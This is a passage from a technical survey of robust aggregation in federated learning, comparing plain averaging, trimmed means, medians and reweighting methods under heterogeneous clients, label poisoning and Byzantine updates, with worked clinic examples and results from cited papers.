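With the best possible coefficient, κ = f/(n − 2f), the condition κB² = 1 becomes f/n = 1/(2 + B²), so the upper and lower bounds break down at the same point. For two corrupted clients in ten, κ is 1/3 and both bounds break down at B² = 3. Below that point, the upper bound on excess loss is four times the lower bound, because its factor is 1/(2μ) rather than 1/(8μ).

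Known rules do not reach the best κ. With two corrupted clients in ten, the proven value for the trimmed mean is 2.7, so its guarantee stops at B² = 0.37. Between 0.37 and 3, the trimmed mean has not been proven either to work or to fail. Training may also slow down, because the proven rate of progress contains the factor 1 − κB². With κ = 1/3 and B² = 2, the guarantee requires three times as many rounds as with B = 0. *Robust Distributed Learning* leaves open whether this slowdown is unavoidable.

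Practical rules have a larger κ than the best rule, so their error floor could be higher than the general lower bound. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, prove that the floor of order κG²/(1 − κB²) is tight. For any κ, G and B with κB² below 1, they construct a training problem and a rule with coefficient κ that together produce an error of this order. The rule adds an error within the limit set by κ in each round, and these errors build up, so training settles at the minimum of a skewed objective.

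An analysis that uses only a rule's κ therefore cannot guarantee a lower floor. The median or the trimmed mean might still do better, because neither was designed to err this way. Ruan and colleagues leave open whether their lower bound holds for a broader range of methods.

They also simulated a one-parameter problem with only honest clients, using a rule whose squared error was exactly κ times the spread. For κ = 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, the final error grew with B², and a larger κ reduced the range of B² that training could tolerate. The condition κB² < 1 puts the limits on B² at 20, 10 and 5, respectively.

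Robust rules can thus introduce error even when no client is corrupted. In the original ten-clinic example, any rule with a finite κ for f = 2 must return 1. If all ten are honest, the squared error is 0.64, a quarter of the spread of 2.56. Ruan and colleagues cite an earlier proof that this ratio can never be below f/(n − f), which is 1/4 here.

Robust rules also did noticeably worse than averaging when 17 honest clients with very uneven class proportions trained a small network on handwritten digits, and momentum made almost no difference. When the clients had similar data but computed each gradient on a single image, momentum brought the rules roughly level with averaging. This agrees with the paper's theory, in which momentum removes the floor's second term, κσ²/(1 − κB²), where σ² is the variance of the noise in each client's gradients.

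### Experiments around the breakdown point

*Robust Distributed Learning* reports a regression experiment with seven honest and three Byzantine clients. Each honest client held one data point, different from the others', which is about as heterogeneous as data can be. The Byzantine clients tried four attacks, including reversing gradients, making small hidden shifts and copying an honest client. The server used the trimmed mean with nearest-neighbour mixing for 40,000 steps. The attacks slowed training, but it converged.

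Theory based on a constant G cannot explain this success, because no constant limits the spread in least-squares regression. The newer condition applies, but the general formula for B² probably cannot guarantee success here. With three corrupted clients in ten, the guarantee requires B² to be below 4/3. The formula gives such a value only if the steepest client's loss is less than 7/6 times as steep as the average loss is in its flattest direction, which is unlikely when each client has one data point.

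A larger version of the experiment had 20 honest clients and between 1 and 19 Byzantine ones. The researchers compared the actual error with the upper bound, which they calculated using the largest κ observed during training. The bound was a good predictor of the error when few clients were corrupted. When more than a quarter of clients were corrupted, the bound exceeded the loss of the untrained model, so it was no longer informative.

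The failure was clearer in classification. Ten honest clients each held images of one digit, and between one and nine Byzantine clients sent reversed gradients. The researchers combined mixing with the trimmed mean, Krum, the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median. Training failed to converge with all four rules once more than a quarter of the clients were Byzantine, well below one half.

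A breakdown point of one quarter corresponds to B² = 2, but the experiment does not establish that value. To estimate G and B, the researchers measured gradients at 101 points on a line between the optimum and a distant model. They considered only values of B² up to the one at which the bound breaks down, and chose the pair of G and B that made the bound smallest. These estimates could not have contradicted the theorem. Four rules also failed under one attack, but that does not mean every rule would have failed.

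### When honest clients share an optimum

The error floor is proportional to G², so it disappears when G = 0. Every honest client's gradient is then zero at the best shared model, which makes that model optimal for all of them. The second premise therefore no longer holds, at least when enough clients have data relevant to each parameter.

Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can then reach the exact optimum despite Byzantine clients. As the model approaches the optimum, the honest gradients all shrink towards zero, so an update that keeps pushing the model elsewhere becomes easier to recognise. The rule has to become more accurate as the honest updates get closer to each other, and the earlier example showed that centred clipping with a fixed radius does not. The theorem also requires B² to be below 1/(60c · f/n), where c is a constant that depends on the rule. If one fifth of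 the clients are corrupted, this limit is 1/(12c).

A shared optimum is plausible for over-parameterised models, which have enough parameters to fit every honest client's training data at once. Karimireddy and colleagues consider this typical of modern deep learning. A large enough model can fit all the data under covariate shift, but under concept shift two hospitals may label the same scan differently, and no model can match both labels unless its input also identifies the hospital.

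Even when a shared optimum exists, a robust rule may not find it. Suppose the clinics' model has a second parameter, φ, which it adds to its prediction only in the region of the two clinics that hold 5. Then θ = 1 and φ = 4 fit all ten clinics perfectly, so this model is optimal for the honest clinics whichever two are corrupted. But the other eight clinics have no patients in that region, so their gradients for φ are always zero. The coordinate-wise median for φ is therefore zero in every round. If φ starts at 0, it stays there, and the model predicts 1 for the region instead of 5.

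In this example G is 0, but B² is at least 3 when the two regional clinics are honest and two others are corrupted, and 3 is the breakdown value for two corrupted clients in ten. All the evidence about φ then comes from two honest clinics, but two corrupted clinics could have forged the same evidence. Plain averaging would learn φ = 4 and predict 5 for patients in the region whether the two regional clinics were honest or not.

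### How gradient differences change during training

The theorems so far take G and B as given. Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*, derive the spread from the data instead. In their linear model, honest client i has its own true parameters θᵢ*, and its labels equal θᵢ* times the input plus noise. The client draws τ new examples in every round. Up to constant factors and with high probability, the spread averaged over all rounds is at most

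Γ + ω²Q + (noise term)/τ

Γ is the squared distance between two honest clients' true parameters, averaged over all pairs. Q is the average squared length of the honest gradient during training. ω² shrinks in proportion to 1/τ, up to logarithmic factors.

Γ and the noise term together correspond to G², and ω² corresponds to B². The limit on the spread is highest when the model is far from the optimum, and it falls towards Γ plus noise as training proceeds. The ω² term appears because small samples can make some clients' losses steeper than others, even when their underlying distributions would make them equally steep. The earlier least-squares example with one data point per client is an extreme case. Larger samples reduce these differences, so for any fixed κ, the condition κB² < 1 holds if clients have enough examples. The corrupted share must still be below one half.

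This does not contradict the lower breakdown point in *Robust Distributed Learning*. The hard cases in that paper require clients whose losses differ in steepness no matter how much data they have. Toso and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the inputs are uncorrelated and have the same variance at every client. They note that rescaling the inputs can satisfy this assumption when the variances and correlations are known.

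However, rescaling can turn one kind of difference into another. Suppose that at two hospitals the label is three times the input, but the input's standard deviation is 1 at the first hospital and 2 at the second. After each hospital divides its inputs by its own standard deviation, the true parameter is 3 at the first and 6 at the second. The rescaling removes the difference in steepness but increases Γ.

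More data cannot reduce Γ, because the honest clients have different parameters, so the error has a floor of order κΓ even when τ is unlimited. If all ten of the original clinics are honest, Γ is 5.12, twice the spread of their values.

The sample requirement can also be hard to meet. Toso and colleagues assume that clients have fresh examples in every round. Clients usually train on the same stored data many times, a case the paper leaves to future work. The result extends to nonlinear models under further conditions, but the number of fresh examples each client needs per round then grows in proportion to the number of parameters. Few phones could supply enough for a network with a million parameters.

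### Worst cases and ordinary cases

The lower bounds describe the hardest losses and the most harmful corrupted clients that the assumptions allow. A given set of hospitals may be a much easier case. In the earlier example with two corrupted clinics at 101, the median was exactly right, even though the server could not prove from the messages that those two were corrupted.

Real corruption often fails to meet the first premise. A crashed program that sends random bits does not behave like an honest client with unusual data, although clinics that share a faulty instrument can do so unintentionally, because they follow the protocol on consistent but wrong numbers. Outside knowledge can also identify corrupted clients. If doctors know that true values at different clinics never differ by more than 1, the two clinics that report 5 must be wrong. A small set of trusted data at the server would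 serve the same purpose and remove the third premise.

Undetectable corruption may do little harm. In Karimireddy and colleagues' copying experiment, centred clipping with bucketing still reached 92.6 per cent accuracy on heterogeneous data, compared with 93.2 per cent when all clients had similar data. The theorems concern loss and gradients, and a classifier can choose the right class for almost every image even when its loss is higher than necessary.

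Some recent work on heterogeneous clients does not account for corrupted ones. *LEAN* (Hu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to adapt a large pre-trained model without averaging the clients' updates. The server keeps a library of small components, each a pair of vectors whose product adjusts the model. A client takes a few components at random, trains them on its own data and returns them for other clients to train further.

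Hu and colleagues illustrate their method with an invented group of islands where observers learn to classify three species of birds. On one type of island, 88 of every 100 birds are black, while the other two types have two black birds each. With an averaging method, accuracy sometimes exceeded 80 per cent but once fell below 60. Their method was generally more accurate and more stable.

The algorithm replaces each old component with the returned one without any check, so the method depends on honest clients. The library in the bird example has six components and each client trains two, so one corrupted island could overwrite a third of the library with arbitrary numbers. If every island is honest, there is no reason to suspect the one that reports mostly black birds.

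## When plain averaging does better than robust aggregation

Robust aggregation protects against clients that can send any update, but its error grows with the differences between honest clients. If corrupted clients can move their updates only a limited distance, plain averaging may do better. Peng and colleagues prove that plain averaging has the smaller error under label poisoning when the data are sufficiently heterogeneous.

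### When a corrupted client can do only so much

Let h be the average of the honest gradients and p the average of the poisoned ones. The mean of all n gradients is

h + (f/n) · (p − h)

If every poisoned gradient is within A of h, the mean is within (f/n)A of h, however much the honest clients' gradients differ from each other.

Suppose one of the eight clinics that report 1 in the original example is poisoned, and the software rejects any number outside the range 1 to 5. The nine honest clinics hold seven 1s and two 5s, so the correct average is 17/9, or about 1.89. The table shows what three rules return, with their errors in brackets. The last column shows the results without the limit.

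| Rule | Poisoned clinic reports 1 | Reports 5 | Reports 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 1.8 (0.09) | 2.2 (0.31) | 11.8 (9.91) |
| Trimmed mean, f = 1 | 1.5 (0.39) | 2 (0.11) | 2 (0.11) |
| Median | 1 (0.89) | 1 (0.89) | 1 (0.89) |

Within the permitted range, the mean is off by at most 0.31, while the trimmed mean can be off by 0.39 and the median is always off by 0.89. If the nine honest clinics all held 1, the two robust rules would be more accurate than the mean. A poisoned report of 5 would move the mean to 1.4, but both robust rules would still return 1.

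Peng and colleagues measure how much honest gradients differ by ξ, the largest distance of any honest gradient from h. They call a rule ρ-robust if its output always lies within ρξ of h. Without assuming that the loss is convex, they bound the squared length of the honest gradient, averaged over T steps of training with momentum. Apart from terms that vanish as T grows, the bound is a constant times ρ²ξ² for a ρ-robust rule and the same constant times (f/n)²A² for plain averaging.

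The next table gives the resulting orders of error when A equals ξ. FABA removes f updates one at a time, each time dropping the one furthest from the mean of the remaining updates.

| Rule | Order of the error | 10% poisoned | 30% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | (f/n)²ξ² | 0.010 ξ² | 0.09 ξ² |
| Trimmed mean | (f/n)²ξ² / (1 − 2f/n)² | 0.016 ξ² | 0.56 ξ² |
| FABA | (f/n)²ξ² / (1 − 3f/n)² | 0.020 ξ² | 9 ξ² |
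| Centred clipping | (f/n)ξ² | 0.10 ξ² | 0.30 ξ² |

When 10 per cent of clients are poisoned, averaging, the trimmed mean and FABA are close. At 30 per cent, FABA is near its breakdown point of one third, and its bound is a hundred times the bound for averaging. The bound for averaging has no breakdown point and holds even if most clients are poisoned, because each poisoned client can do only limited harm.

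These numbers omit constants, some of which are large. For the trimmed mean, the proof gives ρ = 3f/(n − 2f) times the square root of either the number of parameters or the number of honest clients, whichever is smaller. With ten clients, one of them poisoned, and a model with at least nine parameters, ρ² is 1.27, about 80 times the table's 0.016. This is an upper bound, so the trimmed mean may do much better.

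No method that treats all clients alike can do much better than averaging here. Peng and colleagues construct two sets of labels that look identical to the server but have different right answers, an ambiguity that also limits defences against Byzantine clients. On one of the two sets, any method that treats clients alike has an error of at least (f/n)²/8 times the smaller of A² and ξ². Averaging matches this lower bound up to a constant when A is at most ξ. When A is larger, the upper bound for averaging keeps growing with A while the lower bound stays the same.

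Using the largest honest distance, ξ, makes the comparison more favourable to averaging. Suppose 100 of 1,000 clients are poisoned, and the honest gradients all agree except for one at distance ξ. The honest spread G² is then about ξ²/900. The κ bound for the trimmed mean is about 0.84 here, so its squared error is below 0.001 ξ², compared with 0.01 ξ² for averaging. The argument for averaging therefore requires many honest clients to differ, not just one.

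### Why A and ξ can be similar

In softmax regression with K classes, A is at most 2√K times the length of the longest average input, as described earlier. The same limit applies to ξ because honest gradients have the same form. Peng and colleagues also give a lower bound on ξ for the most heterogeneous case, where each honest client holds a single class that no other honest client has. With n − f honest clients, ξ is at least (1 − 1/(n − f))(1 − 1/K) times the length of the longest average input. For nine honest clients and ten classes, this factor is 0.8. If poisoned and honest clients have inputs of similar length, A is then at most 2√10/0.8, or about 8, times ξ.

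A factor of 8 would still matter, because its square is 64. In the experiments, though, the measured A and ξ were close when each client held one class, for softmax regression and for the neural networks. With identically distributed data, ξ was much smaller.

The theorem for averaging uses only the limit A and a limit on gradient noise, so it does not require that the attacker change only labels. It also covers forged images if the client's software clips their pixel values, but A is then larger because a forged image can be brighter than any real one.

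### Ten clients, one of them poisoned

Peng and colleagues tested the theory with nine honest clients and one poisoned client. They trained softmax regression and a small two-layer network on the MNIST handwritten digits, and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. In separate settings, the clients' data were identically distributed, mildly uneven (a Dirichlet parameter of 1), or split so that each client held one class. The poisoned client used either the fixed relabelling or the least-likely-label attack described earlier.

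With identically distributed digits, averaging was clearly the worst rule for softmax regression, although all the rules stayed fairly close to the accuracy reached without an attack. On mildly uneven data, FABA and LFighter did best. LFighter is a defence designed for flipped labels that groups similar gradients and discards the smaller, denser group. When each client held one class, averaging was best for all three models under both attacks, and the trimmed mean failed on the two networks. Averaging also generally stayed ahead on such data when two or three clients were poisoned.

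In the one-class split, every rule fell well short of the unattacked result. Part of that gap is unrelated to the aggregation rule, because with ten classes and ten clients, the poisoned client holds every image of its digit. Even a server that identified and removed that client would have no correct example of the digit to train on.

For the two-layer network on MNIST, the researchers also varied how uneven the data were and what share of its labels the poisoned client flipped. The table gives accuracy in per cent when the client flipped none or all of its labels.

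| Dirichlet parameter | Labels flipped | Averaging | Centred clipping | FABA | LFighter | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (nearly even) | None | 94.4 | 93.9 | 94.1 | 94.2 | 94.3 |
| 5 | All | 94.2 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 94.4 | 93.7 |
| 0.1 | None | 94.1 | 92.5 | 94.0 | 91.7 | 91.3 |
| 0.1 | All | 83.3 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 94.5 | 80.5 |
| 0.03 | None | 94.3 | 93.0 | 86.3 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| 0.03 | All | 83.1 | 81.5 | 74.4 | 94.0 | 75.1 |
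| 0.01 (very uneven) | None | 94.6 | 91.6 | 86.8 | 86.8 | 80.1 |
| 0.01 | All | 85.1 | 82.8 | 77.3 | 81.6 | 72.6 |

At a parameter of 0.01, averaging was the most accurate rule at every level of flipping because the other rules were less accurate even without an attack. Under complete flipping, averaging lost 9.5 points, more than any other rule, while the trimmed mean lost only 7.5. But with clean data at all ten clients, the trimmed mean was already 14.5 points below averaging. The paper's title calls averaging "more robust", which fits its higher accuracy under attack but not its larger loss of accuracy.

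Averaging can also do much worse than robust aggregation. With every label flipped, it scored about 11 points lower than LFighter at parameter values of 0.1 and 0.03. A client that flips all its labels is easier to recognise than one that flips only some. At a parameter value of 0.05, FABA scored 89.8 per cent when no labels were flipped, 86.0 when a fifth were, and 93.8 when all were. A rule that always removes one client does least damage when the client that stands out is the one with bad data.

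Peng and colleagues recommend averaging when the data are sufficiently heterogeneous or when the disturbance from poisoned labels is comparable to the differences among honest clients. Their evidence covers small models, ten clients and attacks on labels, not forged messages.

### Are poisoned data as harmful as forged messages?

Peng and colleagues' result and the work that found data poisoning about as harmful as Byzantine messages assume attackers with different powers, so the two need not conflict. The 2024 paper by Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues sets no limit on how much poisoned clients can disturb training, so plain averaging has no guarantee in that setting.

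The earlier equivalence proof by Farhadkhani and colleagues concerns personalised training, in which each client keeps its own model and a penalty ties it to a shared one. If the penalty is the squared distance between the two models, a client's pull on the shared model grows with that distance, so a dishonest client can pull as hard as it likes. The researchers converted such an attack into a small poisoned dataset and used it to bias the shared model. They then replaced the squared distance with a smoothed version of the plain distance, which caps each client's pull. In their experiment, this stopped the attacker from steering the model arbitrarily. The cap plays the same role as A, but it comes from the choice of penalty rather than a limit on the data.

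The discussion so far concerns how well training minimises the honest clients' loss on the data they hold. A model also has a generalisation error, the difference between its loss on new examples and its loss on the training examples. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) show in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* that the two threats affect this error differently.

The analysis uses uniform stability, which is the most that changing one honest training example can change the model's loss on any example, averaged over the algorithm's random choices. If this is at most ε, the expected generalisation error is also at most ε, because a model that depends very little on any one example cannot have fitted the peculiarities of its training set.

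Boudou and colleagues analyse a robust rule called SMEA. It considers every group of n − f gradients, finds the group that varies least along its most variable direction, and returns that group's average. They assume convex losses whose gradients have length at most C. With m examples per client, T steps and a small enough step size η, data poisoning can raise the stability bound to at most

2ηC²T · [f/(n − f) + 1/((n − f)m)]

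and some datasets come within a constant factor of this. With Byzantine clients, the term f/(n − f) gives way to one of order √(f/(n − 2f)), at least when a third or more of the clients are corrupted. For 40 corrupted clients in 100, the two expressions are 0.67 and 1.4. For 49 they are 0.96 and 4.9.

Byzantine clients gain this advantage by reacting to what the others send. Suppose four of ten clients are Byzantine and each honest client's gradient is constant. Three honest clients send 1 and three send −1, so the honest average is 0 and the variance is 1. The Byzantine clients all send 2.06. Together with two of the honest clients that send 1, they form a group with a variance of only 0.25, so SMEA selects that group and returns its average, 1.71. If one example in an honest client's data changes, that client's message shifts slightly. The Byzantine clients see the shift and send enormous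 numbers instead, which SMEA discards, returning almost exactly 0. Changing one example therefore reduces each step from 1.71η to almost nothing, and the two runs grow further apart with each step.

Poisoned clients cannot do this, because they must fix their data before training starts and their gradients can be no longer than C. Changing one example in an honest client's data may still lead SMEA to select a different group, but any two groups of n − f clients have at least n − 2f members in common. At most f gradients in the average are therefore replaced, which moves the average by at most 2fC/(n − f), or 1.33 in the example with ten clients. The gradients that both groups share do not increase the distance between the models, because the losses are convex.

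The distinction between poisoned data and forged messages does not appear in training error. That analysis depends only on how far the server's direction is from the honest gradient, and in the worst case poisoned data can distort the direction as much as forged messages can. Stability analysis compares two whole runs, so its result depends on whether the corrupted updates change smoothly with the model.

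Plain averaging does well by this measure. Under data poisoning, the mean of all the gradients is still the gradient of a convex loss, so changing one example has only its ordinary effect, of order 1/(nm). The bound for SMEA adds a term, f/(n − f), that is f · m times as large as the bound's ordinary term. With one poisoned client and 1,000 examples at each client, that is a factor of 1,000, and collecting more examples at each client does not shrink the added term. Boudou and colleagues know of no robust rule that avoids this loss of stability, and leave open whether one exists. A stable model can still be a bad one, since averaging may reliably produce a model distorted by the poisoned data.

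When fewer than one third of clients are corrupted, it remains open whether the gap between Byzantine clients and data poisoning is a constant factor or a difference in order. The upper bound for Byzantine clients is of order √(f/(n − f)), which is 0.33 at 10 per cent corruption, compared with 0.11 for data poisoning, but there is no matching lower bound. Boudou and colleagues simulated 15 clients, one to seven of them corrupted, using the hard case from their proof. Byzantine clients caused a larger generalisation error than the worst data poisoning at every number of corrupted clients tested.

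Boudou and colleagues assume that each client collects its data once and reuses it. When clients instead get fresh examples in every round, as in the 2024 paper, the two threats lead to comparable loss on new data. The ratio in the new theorem also comes from an example with one data point per client, built to make generalisation error proportional to stability. The example proves that the gap can occur but doesn't show how large it is for ordinary data.

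In practice, it therefore helps to force clients to follow the protocol. Boudou and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which let a client prove that it computed its update from data it committed to beforehand, and that the data lie in a permitted range, without revealing the data. A Byzantine client can then no longer send arbitrary updates, but it can still poison its data, because the proof doesn't show that the data are true.

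### How many clients can an attacker control?

Both the theory and most experiments assume that a substantial share of clients are corrupted. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) objected in *Back to the Drawing Board* that this bears little relation to systems in use. Earlier studies commonly assumed that 20 to 50 per cent of clients were compromised. For a keyboard app with a billion installations, 25 per cent would be 250 million phones.

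The paper proposed limits of 0.1 per cent of devices for data poisoning and 0.01 per cent for attacks that forge updates, since forging updates requires breaking into each phone and keeping up with changes to the app's code. An attacker with that much control could earn more from stolen logins or ransomware. Still, 0.01 per cent of a billion phones is 100,000. At the paper's figure of $25 per device, buying them would cost $2.5 million, which some attackers could afford.

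The researchers simulated 34,000 clients with handwritten characters (the FEMNIST dataset), 1,000 with CIFAR-10 images and 5,000 with shopping records, and drew 25 or 50 clients for each round. According to the paper's introduction, data poisoning at 0.1 per cent lowered the accuracy of plain averaging from 83.4 to 81.4 per cent on the characters, from 86.6 to 85.1 on CIFAR-10 and from 85.4 to 85.3 on the shopping records. Forged updates at 0.01 per cent lowered it to 73.4 on the characters, 82.9 on CIFAR-10 and 76.4 on the shopping records. The results section gives different drops in accuracy for the characters, about 5 points from data poisoning and 2 from forged updates.

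Plain averaging is less robust to forged updates than Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude. They call it highly robust in practice because most rounds include no compromised client. But if 0.01 per cent of clients are compromised and the server samples 50 clients per round for 500 rounds, it can expect to draw a compromised client two or three times, and has about a 90 per cent chance of drawing at least one. The simulated attacker multiplied its update by an enormous number, and they say that one such update prevents any further learning. The reported scores look good because they are the highest accuracy reached during training, which can precede the attack. To recover that accuracy, a server would have to notice the collapse and go back to an earlier model.

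The case against elaborate defences is stronger, because a simple one often does about as well. Norm bounding clips updates at a fixed threshold and then averages them. With up to 1 per cent of clients compromised, it kept the loss below 1 point in most settings, as did the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum, a version of Krum that averages several selected updates. In a run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1 per cent compromised, norm bounding lost less than 5 points and the other two lost nothing. On FEMNIST, with 10 per cent compromised, attacks harmed the trimmed mean more than norm bounding.

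Some robust rules also reduced accuracy when there was no attack. On unevenly distributed CIFAR-10 images, averaging, norm bounding and the trimmed mean all reached 86.6 per cent, while the geometric median reached 84.6, Bulyan 81.1 and Krum 46.9.

Limiting the number of examples per client was effective by itself against data poisoning. The strongest attacks gave each poisoned client 20,000 or more examples, compared with about 20 for an honest client in the FEMNIST runs, because training on more flipped labels produces an update with a larger norm. When poisoned datasets were no more than 1,000 times the honest average and at most 1 per cent of clients were compromised, the attacks did negligible damage on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, even with plain averaging.

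Shejwalkar and colleagues consider forged updates implausible among organisations such as banks and hospitals, because contracts bind the partners and professionals maintain their software. They simulated poisoning by the organisations' customers, either spread over 50 organisations or concentrated in a few, and found that it had no effect, even with plain averaging. But contracts do not prevent honest mistakes, and one faulty hospital among the eight in the German heart study would be 12.5 per cent of the clients.

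Later papers disputed parts of this argument. Farhadkhani and colleagues presented their equivalence proof as a response to the objection that forged gradients are unrealistic. They also noted that fake accounts are cheap on many platforms and that Facebook reported removing around 6 billion of them in 2019. Shejwalkar and colleagues had assumed that the provider keeps such accounts out, so their percentages apply only when it succeeds. Peng and colleagues agreed that averaging can be robust, but they found the tiny shares too restrictive and the argument lacking in theoretical support, so they tested shares of 10 per cent and more.

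The small shares also apply only to attacks meant to lower overall accuracy. Shejwalkar and colleagues exclude backdoors, which they say simple label flipping can plant even in defended systems.

### Which rule suits which conditions

The guarantees give a rough test. In a single round, averaging is off by at most (f/n)A. A rule with the best possible κ is off by at most √(f/(n − 2f)) · G. Averaging has the better guarantee when

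A/G < n/√(f(n − 2f))

The threshold on the right side is about 32 with one corrupted client in 1,000, 3.5 with one in ten, and 2.9 with three in ten. When corruption is rarer, each corrupted client must be able to do more harm before a robust rule does better than plain averaging. Real rules have a larger κ than the best possible rule, so their thresholds are higher. For the trimmed mean with one corrupted client in ten, the threshold is about 9.

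The server cannot reliably measure A or G, but the engineers often know something about both. A is limited if clients demonstrably run the right software, the software restricts inputs and the number of examples, and the loss has bounded gradients. G is large if the clients serve different populations and many of them hold data that few others have. When A is limited and G is large, averaging is the better choice. Unlike most robust rules, it also works with ordinary secure aggregation.

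A robust rule is the better choice when clients can send arbitrary messages, when one client's data can shift the average without limit, as a reported value of 101 did in the clinic example, or when honest clients are similar enough that the rule does little harm. LFighter's results on moderately uneven data also support using a specialised defence when the expected corruption is complete and consistent, as when a hospital has swapped two labels throughout its data.

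Norm bounding suits cases between these. The server shortens any update longer than a threshold τ, so no corrupted update can end up more than 2τ from the average of the shortened honest updates. The server therefore enforces a limit like A, even on Byzantine clients, but it also shortens long updates from honest clients.

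## Protecting rare data and excluding corrupted data

A client's loss can be high because training has neglected its data or because the data are wrong. Worst-case training raises that client's weight, which helps if the data were neglected but does harm if they are wrong. Many defences against corruption lower the weight, with the opposite effects.

### Opposite responses to a high loss

In the table's first column, two corrupted clinics report 101, and the right answer is 1. In the second column, two honest clinics hold 5, and the average of all ten clinics is 1.8.

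| Method | Eight clinics report 1, two report 101 | Eight clinics report 1, two report 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 21 | 1.8 |
| Worst-case training | 51 | 3 |
| Median | 1 | 1 |

Worst-case training does more damage than plain averaging in the first case. Its result of 51 gives each of the eight honest clinics a loss of 1,250. The result would still be 51 if only one clinic in a thousand reported 101, because the largest loss does not depend on how many clinics share it. Averaging would then give 1.1.

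The median is exactly right in the first case, but in the second it ignores the two honest clinics. Each has a loss of 8, compared with 2 under worst-case training.

### Outliers in ordinary data

Worst-case training can fail without any attacker. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) studied this kind of training in the centralised setting, where the groups to protect are often unknown. One method they tested minimises the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the fraction α of examples with the highest losses. If every group makes up at least α of the data, no group's average loss can exceed the CVaR. A second method, χ²-DRO, increases the weight of high-loss examples more smoothly.

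They trained a small neural network on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a person will reoffend within two years. Both worst-case methods had lower accuracy than ordinary training, both on average and for the group with the lowest accuracy, out of four defined by race and sex. Their accuracy also jumped up and down during training, although their losses fell steadily.

To test whether outliers were the cause, the researchers trained an ordinary model and removed the 200 examples with the highest losses. They did this five times, leaving 4,049 of the original 5,049 examples. Both worst-case methods became accurate and stable on the remaining data. When the researchers then flipped a fifth of the remaining labels at random, performance fell only slightly with ordinary training but sharply with the worst-case methods.

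The researchers knew which labels were wrong in the second step, so it provides stronger evidence. The thousand examples they removed were not necessarily errors, because a person whose behaviour is hard to predict from the recorded features also has a high loss.

### Discarding the highest losses

The remedy, DORO, changes each training step as follows:

1. Compute the loss of every example in the batch.
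2. Set aside the share ε with the highest losses.
3. Apply CVaR or χ²-DRO to the rest, and update the model.

An example set aside in one step can count again later, once the model has changed.

A version of the clinic example with both rare and faulty data shows when this works. Suppose seven clinics hold 1, two honest clinics hold 5, and one faulty clinic reports 101. A server that minimises the largest loss gets 51. If it first sets aside the highest loss, or the two highest, it gets 3, which protects the clinics holding 5 and ignores the faulty one. If it sets aside three, it gets 1 and no longer protects the clinics holding 5. The method works here because the faulty report is more extreme than the unusual honest ones. If the 101 were honest and the 5s were faulty, the same procedure would discard an honest clinic.

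Zhai and colleagues leave the choice of ε to the user and say it must be at least the true share of outliers. It also can't be much larger. On CelebA, a set of face photographs, the smallest group was about 0.8 per cent of the data, and the worst group's accuracy was highest when DORO discarded 0.5 per cent and fell when it discarded more. The table gives the worst group's accuracy on COMPAS, CelebA and CivilComments, a set of online comments that a model classifies as toxic or not.

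| Method | COMPAS (%) | CelebA (%) | CivilComments (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.8 | 53.9 | 64.6 |
| CVaR | 68.2 | 66.4 | 63.9 |
| CVaR with DORO | 69.1 | 72.2 | 68.0 |
| χ²-DRO | 67.3 | 67.8 | 65.6 |
| χ²-DRO with DORO | 69.2 | 68.3 | 67.2 |

DORO improved on plain worst-case training in every case, though some of the gains on the two larger datasets are within the margins of error. However, the researchers chose the settings and the final model by the worst group's accuracy, which requires labels showing who belongs to which group. None of the ways they tried to choose a model without these labels was satisfactory.

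The theory also shows how hard it is to protect a small group. Let σ² be a limit on the average squared loss over clean data, and let α be the smallest group's share. Zhai and colleagues prove that the worst group's average loss is at most the larger of three times the DORO loss and

(3σ/α) · √(ε/(1 − ε))

For a group with 1 per cent of the data and 1 per cent corruption, this expression is about 30σ. But the definition of σ already limits that group's average loss to σ/√α, or 10σ. The theorem improves on that limit only when the corrupted share is below roughly a ninth of the group's share, or about 0.1 per cent here. DORO may do better than its bound, but the bound provides no useful guarantee for a group as rare as the errors.

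### Giving less weight to high-loss clients

Li, Ngai and colleagues (2022), in *Auto-weighted Robust Federated Learning with Corrupted Data Sources*, apply the opposite of worst-case training to whole clients. Like FedLAW, their method, ARFL, chooses the weights to make AFL's weighted sum of losses small, but it uses a penalty instead of a cap to spread the weight over many clients:

minimise over θ and λ: λ₁L₁(θ) + … + λₙLₙ(θ) + (c/2) · (λ₁²/m₁ + … + λₙ²/mₙ)

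Here mᵢ is the number of examples at client i. The last term is smallest when each client's weight matches its share of the data, so a very large c gives FedAvg. A c near zero puts all the weight on the client with the lowest loss. For values of c in between, a client's weight falls as its loss rises. If the clients with nonzero weight hold M examples in total, a client's weight reaches zero when its loss exceeds their average loss by c/M.

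The constant c sets how different a client may be before the server treats it as corrupted. Suppose the ten clinics have M examples in total, split equally. With c = M, ARFL excludes the two clinics that hold 5, and the model settles at 1. With c = 10M, those clinics keep about half their usual weight and the model settles at 1.39, but two clinics reporting 101 would still get no weight.

Li and colleagues tested ARFL on CIFAR-10, handwritten characters and Shakespeare's plays. In the hardest test, half the clients were corrupted, and each gave all its examples the same wrong label. ARFL reached 70.3 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, 81.3 per cent on the handwritten characters and 51.7 per cent on Shakespeare, beating the next best method by 18.5, 14.2 and 9.9 points. In an additional test on the handwritten characters, it stayed above 79 per cent even with 70 per cent of clients corrupted.

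These results are consistent with the proof that no method can guarantee anything once half the clients are corrupted, because that proof allows corrupted clients to cooperate. Li and colleagues assume that each corrupted client's data are corrupted independently, so the honest clients can still be the largest group that agrees. They also assume that corrupted clients have higher losses than honest ones and report them truthfully. A corrupted client that falsely reported a very small loss would receive a large weight.

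The experiments do not show how much the defence hurts performance when every client is honest. For clean data, the researchers set c to 10,000M, which makes ARFL almost the same as FedAvg, and they lowered it to M only for the corrupted data. Anyone deploying ARFL would have to choose c without knowing whether the data was corrupted.

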